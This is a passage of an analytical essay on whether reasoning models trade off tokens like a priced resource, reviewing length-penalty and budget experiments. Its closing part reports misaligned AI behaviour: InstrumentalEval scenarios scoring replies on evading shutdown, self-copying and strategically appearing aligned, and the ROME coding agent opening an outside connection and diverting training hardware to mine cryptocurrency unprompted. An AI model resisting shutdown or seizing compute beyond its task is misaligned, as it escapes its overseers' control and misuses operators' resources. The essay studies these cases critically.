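A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same penalty per token, applied to every attempt for one copy and only to correct answers for the other. It would then test both on three kinds of problem that look alike: some they can solve with long reasoning, some they can't solve at any length, and some with a missing fact. If both copies can recognize the hopeless problems, priced resource-seeking predicts that only the copy penalized for every attempt will learn to abandon them early. If the model instead has a limit on effort that doesn't depend on the penalty, both copies should stop at about the same length, even on problems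 that longer reasoning would solve. If effort depends on how a question looks, each copy should treat all three kinds alike.

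## What happens when the price changes or does not apply

If the price of tokens falls, or a right answer becomes more valuable, a model engaged in priced spending should write more, while a model with its own limit should stop at about the same point as before. The cleanest test would change the price after training and let the model know. Several experiments come close, but most either train a separate model at each price or train one model to follow a setting in its prompt.

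### Training at different prices

Xiang and colleagues trained two copies of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with ALP, one at ten times the strength of the other, and limited both to 4,096 tokens in training and testing.

| Penalty strength (β) | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | OlympiadBench tokens | OlympiadBench accuracy | AIME tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 679 | 79% | 1,631 | 51% | 2,740 | 25% |
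| 0.00000001 | 1,063 | 78% | 2,070 | 49% | 2,993 | 21% |

Answers were longer when the token price was lower, as priced spending predicts. But they grew by 384 tokens on MATH-500 and only 253 on the harder AIME problems, whereas in the earlier worked example, a tenfold price cut adds far more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones. The 4,096-token limit may explain this difference, since it left AIME answers little room to grow. It may also explain why the longer answers were slightly less accurate, because more of them would have reached the limit before finishing.

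The lengths look too short for the nominal price. In the worked example's formula, a tenfold price cut adds 384 tokens if *τ* is about 170 tokens. The best length at the higher price would then be about 1,800 tokens, but the model averaged 679. This is only a rough check, because an average over 500 different problems needn't follow one curve. Still, it fits the earlier finding that the effective price can be much higher than the nominal one.

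The effective length penalty may also have changed much less than tenfold. This would happen if the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards plus 0.000001. In a group where every attempt is right and lengths have a spread of 200 tokens, the higher β would then raise the effect of 200 tokens on the score only from 0.67 to 0.95. Xiang and colleagues observe that the larger penalty shortens answers faster, so the model with the smaller penalty may not have finished shortening its answers after 100 steps.

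Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, tried a wider range of strengths with an algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread. They had first tried GRPO and abandoned it because the division made answers shrink very quickly. In their reward a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\text{length}}}$$

where *α* sets the strength of the incentive. (The exponent can vary, but they use the square root in their analysis.) The bonus for brevity fades as answers get longer. With *α* at 4, shortening a right answer from 400 tokens to 300 adds 0.031, while shortening one from 9,000 to 8,900 adds 0.00024.

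Training used only GSM8K problems and limited answers to 2,000 tokens, so the model was never trained with the incentive on competition problems. The next table compares two versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its last two columns, calculated from the average lengths and accuracies, give the reward each version would earn if *α* were 10.

| Test | Trained with *α* = 1 | Trained with *α* = 10 | Reward, first version | Reward, second version |
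|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 429 tokens, 91.6% | 133 tokens, 87.6% | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| MATH-500 | 2,015 tokens, 91.2% | 816 tokens, 78.9% | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| AIME 2024 | 9,301 tokens, 55.0% | 7,242 tokens, 42.3% | 0.61 | 0.47 |

On grade-school problems, the second version lost four percentage points of accuracy but gave answers less than a third as long, a net gain under its own reward. On the other two tests, MATH-500 and AIME, the change was a net loss, so a model that applied the *α* = 10 reward to every problem would have kept the longer reasoning there. This one seems to have learned a terser way of working on easy problems and carried it over to problems where it lowered the reward, which fits habit best. The results for intermediate values of *α* are uneven, though. With *α* at 3, the average on AIME was 10,863 tokens, more than with *α* at 1.

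Both experiments trained a separate model at each price, so they show how training responds to price. The results would look the same whether the models had learned different habits or weighed tokens differently.

### An effort setting in the prompt

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, trained a single model to work under many limits. They added a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort" to each problem, with percentages from 20 to 100. A right answer earned 1 only if it was shorter than

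$$\text{limit} = \text{effort} \times 2.5 \times \text{average length of right answers to that problem}$$

and anything longer earned 0. If right answers average 1,000 tokens, the limit is 2,500 at 100% effort, 1,000 at 40% and 500 at 20%. Tokens within the limit are free, so the setting works more like a budget than a price.

At the start of training, the effort setting made no difference to the length of answers. By the end, higher settings generally brought longer and more accurate answers. On an easy problem about sharing out gold coins, the model used 224 tokens at 50% effort and 1,183 at 100%, and was right both times. On an AIME problem at 50% effort, it used 3,503 tokens, wrote that it was not sure, and gave 73 instead of the correct answer, 371. The setting also worked on subjects outside the training data, including graduate-level science questions and the American law school admission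 test.

A finished model can change how much it writes from one prompt to the next, and e1 has no limit that holds at every setting. But training rewarded e1 for following the setting, so we can't infer from its behavior what it would do if someone announced a new price in different terms, such as by saying that tokens now cost twice as much.

The size of the cuts also reflects the reward. A given setting shortened answers by roughly the same percentage on MATH-500, the AMC (an easier school competition than the AIME) and the AIME. The e1 limit is a multiple of each problem's average answer length, so its training encouraged roughly equal percentage cuts. Priced spending would instead produce larger percentage cuts where progress is slow.

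One result looks more like priced spending. At 70% effort and above, the 7-billion-parameter model used a smaller share of its tokens on easy problems, but this skew disappeared at low effort. In the worked example, a high enough price also leads the model to abandon the hard problem while still working on the easy one. But accuracy was much lower at low effort, and Kleinman and colleagues ranked problems by solve rate. If the model failed a problem only because it stopped early, that problem would have moved toward the hard end of the ranking, and its short answers would have counted as answers to a hard problem. This change in ranking seems the likelier explanation, since equal percentage cuts across the three tests would have preserved the skew.

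Kleinman and colleagues also worked out which setting a user should choose, and their rule is the same as the earlier stopping rule. To set realistic prices, they made the price of a token inversely proportional to the time students get in exams, which is 12 minutes for an AIME problem and three for an AMC problem. With these prices, the best setting was about the same for every test, and it fell as tokens became more expensive. Here it is the user who compares price and benefit, and the model carries out the instruction.

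### Stopping policies outside the model

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, described a system that does respond to token prices in the way the theory recommends. They left the reasoning model unchanged and added a small network that reads its internal activity at intervals. The network estimates four probabilities:

- the model would be right if it answered now
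- it will be right if it finishes
- it will have a right answer at some later point
- its current answer is the one it will finish with

A simple formula determines whether to stop or continue based on these estimates and, in some versions, the number of tokens used so far. The researchers fitted the formula to maximize accuracy minus the price of the tokens, at five prices from 0.002 to 0.05 per thousand tokens.

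The fitted policies changed with the price. At low prices they rarely stopped, and the decision depended mostly on how much the model had already written. At high prices they stopped when the current answer was likely to be the final one, or when finishing was unlikely to improve it.

This is almost purely priced spending, but an outside controller does it, not the reasoning model. Researchers chose the prices and fitted the controller to them, and the controller cuts the model off.

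The controller could save 41% of the tokens of Qwen3-1.7B and 51% of those of OLMo-3-7B-Think with no loss of accuracy, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. When nobody controls their length, then, the models use many tokens that no price above zero would justify. Their internal activity contained signs of when to stop, as Zhou and colleagues had found in the text of the reasoning, but the models kept writing.

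A model acting in text-based games showed a similar mismatch. In ALFWorld, where it carries out household tasks, thinking before each action raised its success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%. In ScienceWorld, where it does simple science experiments, the controller removed 85% of the thinking without lowering the score.

Training on accuracy minus price also doesn't guarantee a policy that weighs the two. When Ni and colleagues trained the same small network directly on that difference from a random start, it learned either to always stop or to never stop. Once a policy almost always makes the same choice, the training signal that could correct it nearly vanishes. However, a larger controller from another team did learn useful policies from direct training.

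### A budget shared between problems

A price on tokens doesn't have to appear in the reward. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model three mathematics problems in one prompt and, in their main example, 5,120 tokens for all three. The reward depended on the share of correct answers and on their format, with no term for length. The researchers grouped the problems so that each prompt had about the same average difficulty, and put them in random order.

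When a model has a fixed token budget for several problems, the tokens it uses on one are not available for the others, so Omohundro's resource balance principle applies directly. If the budget were one token larger and divided among the problems as well as possible, the expected number of right answers would rise by an amount economists call the "shadow price" of a token. This shadow price plays the same role as the penalty per token in the earlier stopping rule.

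In the worked example, at a price of 0.02 per thousand tokens, the best plan used 1,500 tokens on the easy problem and 8,700 on the hard one. A model with a shared budget of 10,200 tokens and no penalty should divide them the same way. If the budget fell to 5,100, the model should use about 1,200 and 3,900, and the shadow price would rise to 0.066. If the budget were larger than the model could use, the shadow price would be zero.

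After training, Yang and colleagues gave the models one problem at a time and up to 32,768 tokens, so tokens saved on one problem could no longer be used on another. The models still wrote less than they had before training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its tokens by 40% on MATH-500 and by 63% on the harder 2025 AIME, as we would expect if tokens were scarce. A 4-billion-parameter model cut more on the easier test, by 28% on MATH-500 and 16% on the AIME.

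The larger model became more accurate on all five test sets. The smaller one improved on three, but its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500 and from 40.0% to 33.3% on the AIME, a difference of two problems. These drops conflict with the abstract, which describes accuracy as consistently maintained or improved. On MATH-500, the smaller model seems to have kept saving tokens that would have helped it.

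Yang and colleagues also varied the number of problems in the prompt. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 2023 AMC. The total is calculated from the average per problem.

| Problems in the prompt | Tokens each, before training | Accuracy, before | Tokens each, after training | Total tokens, after | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,713 | 85.0% | 2,637 | 2,637 | 87.5% |
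| 2 | 4,697 | 75.0% | 1,705 | 3,410 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 5,429 | 55.0% | 1,376 | 4,128 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 47.5% | 1,186 | 4,744 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 4,584 | 22.5% | 1,013 | 5,065 | 50.0% |

The model seems to have learned how long a response can be and to have fitted the problems into that length. Even with five problems, the whole response stayed just under the 5,120 tokens allowed in training, although the test allowed more than six times as many. Totals on the 2025 AIME and Minerva problem sets were also below 5,120 at every group size. A learned length limit is a simpler explanation than the researchers' own, which is that the model developed an awareness of resource pressure by itself.

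This looks like restraint, because the model kept to its limit when further tokens were free and would probably have helped. But the limit began as an outside cutoff, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the cutoff had moved. A model that knew its new budget might have written more. Brevity also doesn't explain all of the fall in accuracy, since the untrained model used far more tokens on each problem and its accuracy fell further. The pattern may be specific to the smaller model, as the larger one still averaged 17,498 tokens on a single AIME problem.

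In another comparison, Yang and colleagues trained models on groups of three, four and five problems, then tested them on one problem at a time. Their answers on the AIME averaged 5,408, 4,447 and 5,852 tokens respectively, so they did not get steadily shorter as the training groups got larger. They should have if the budget was the same for all three models, because larger groups would have made tokens scarcer.

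The same researchers also replaced the shared budget's indirect pressure with an explicit length penalty. In one version, solving every problem earned 5 and a response of maximum length lost 1. A model that used the full length and solved a quarter of the problems would still have scored higher than one that wrote almost nothing. Training nevertheless drove accuracy to zero as responses became shorter, so a model can end up with a policy that scores poorly even under the penalty it was trained with. Rescaling can't easily explain the collapse, because the algorithm, according to the paper's formula, doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

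### Points for a right answer

Raising the payoff should have the same effect as lowering the price. Kleinman and colleagues ran a version of this test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model by telling it in the prompt that a right answer was worth between one and five points. The reward was

$$\text{correctness} - \frac{\lambda}{\text{points}} \times \text{length}$$

Multiplying this by the number of points gives points × correctness − *λ* × length, so the best length is the same as if the answer earned that many points and the price stayed fixed.

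With *λ* at 0.0001, the penalty for a thousand tokens is 0.1 on a one-point question and 0.02 on a five-point question. In the worked example, the lower penalty would raise the best length from 1,000 tokens to 1,500 on the easy problem and from 2,200 to 8,700 on the hard one. But the trained model wrote no more for five points than for one. With *λ* at 0.001, it wrote more when the points were higher, but only within a narrow range, and its answers averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test.

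The training algorithm may explain why the model did not respond to the stakes even though training included them, so this result may be weaker evidence against priced spending than it first appears. Kleinman and colleagues used GRPO without modification, and all 16 attempts in a group had the same number of points at stake. When all 16 were right, dividing by the spread of their rewards would have removed the points from the calculation.

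In a group with eight right answers and a 200-token spread in length, the points still matter, but only a little at the lower *λ*, where an extra 200 tokens lower the score by about 0.04 for one point and 0.008 for five. At the higher *λ*, the drops are about 0.37 and 0.08, which is a much clearer signal to learn from. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they match the pattern of results.

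The model could learn to use the points. When Kleinman and colleagues replaced the length penalty with e1's limit and loosened it for questions worth more points, both length and accuracy rose with the points. Whether a model responds to stakes therefore depends on how its training used them.

Kleinman and colleagues did not test the points on a model that had never trained with them, which would be more revealing for the present question. Researchers could take a model trained under one fixed payoff, tell it that the next problem is worth ten times as much as usual, and measure how much more it writes on problems where longer reasoning is known to help. They would need a control prompt that asks for care without mentioning stakes, because encouragement alone can change behavior, as it did when Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it".

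### Text the penalty does not count

If a model treats tokens as a priced resource, it should prefer an unpenalized substitute when one is available. For example, a penalty on only the marked reasoning section would give the model an incentive to move its reasoning into the answer.

Ling and colleagues found something similar, which they describe under the heading "Thought disappears". Before training, their model used the marked section on every problem. After training, it did so on 26 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, 162 of 500 MATH-500 problems, and all 30 AIME problems.

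Ling and colleagues counted every token of the output, though, including the answer, so the model was not avoiding the penalty. In one of their examples, the untrained model solved a problem about a car wash in the marked section and then again in the answer, using 265 tokens. After training, it solved the problem once, using 54. On easy problems, the marked section had mostly duplicated the answer, so dropping it saved tokens without losing any working.

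The researchers take the result as a sign that the model can tell when a question is simple enough to answer without a thinking stage. That is plausible, and it is consistent with all three readings. Testing whether reasoning moves to wherever it isn't penalized would have required training one copy of the model with a penalty on the whole output and another with a penalty on the marked section alone. If the second copy wrote long answers full of working, it would be saving only the tokens that the penalty counts. Even that wouldn't prove that the model had weighed the penalty, because training could have reinforced the longer answers without any such weighing.

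### Tools, copies and hardware

Ling and colleagues' models and e1 still saved tokens on problems unlike those in training, but neither experiment measured whether the models also used less of other resources, such as tool calls, money or computer time.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' account of a coding agent called ROME, offers a little evidence on tool calls. While choosing examples for ROME to imitate, they found that long, repetitive reasoning made the agent less efficient and worse at using tools. Examples of reasoning without tools tended to make it repeat tool calls unnecessarily. Wasteful habits in text may therefore spread to tool use, and if so, frugal habits might too. However, the developers report no test of a length penalty and give no figures for these observations.

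If tokens carry a penalty and tool calls do not, a model that saves tokens only because of the penalty should make more tool calls whenever they replace reasoning. If it made fewer tool calls as well, that would be evidence for habit or general restraint over priced resource-seeking.

Some researchers have looked for resource-seeking more directly by asking models what they would do. *InstrumentalEval*, in the UK AI Security Institute's public collection, is an outside contributor's version of one such test. It gives a model written scenarios, and a second model labels each reply "convergence" if it shows behavior that would be useful for almost any goal, or "no convergence" if it doesn't. When GPT-4o filled both roles, it labeled 53.9% of the replies as convergence.

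| Type of scenario | Convergence | Convergence in the original version |
|---|---|---|
| Evading shutdown | 95% | 100% |
| Running multiple AI copies | 85% | 77% |
| Hiding unwanted behavior | 55% | 45% |
| Strategically appearing aligned | 36% | 64% |
| Hacking computer systems | 10% | 0% |
| Deceptive behavior | 0% | 9% |

None of the six types is specifically about acquiring resources. Running copies comes closest, since copies need computers. The samples are also small. The published percentages fit a total of 76 scenarios, with 13 about running copies, so the gap between 85% and 77% is one reply, and the gap for appearing aligned would be three replies out of 11.

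A larger problem is that the replies are only text. A model that describes how it would copy itself to another server doesn't gain a server or give anything up. The label also depends on the second model's judgment of what the first was doing, and a plan written because the scenario asks for one may look like a plan the model would carry out. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would take resources if it could.

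The test would be more useful if researchers gave it to the same model before and after training with a length penalty, to see whether learning to save tokens changed the score. They would have to account for the length of the replies, because a shorter reply contains less text for the second model to label.

*Let It Flow* reports that during ROME's training, the developers traced security alerts to the agent's own tool use. Without any instruction, the agent had opened a remote connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency, neither of which its tasks required. The reward the developers describe was positive only when the agent passed every software test, and it was smaller when success took more steps. It included no penalty for hardware use.

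ROME's developers call these events "instrumental side effects", but mined currency would not have helped the agent pass a software test, and they don't show what led it to start mining. They had also removed long-winded reasoning from ROME's training examples, but it isn't clear whether the version that diverted the hardware had trained on those filtered examples. We therefore can't tell from this incident whether an agent that reasons concisely will also use hardware sparingly.
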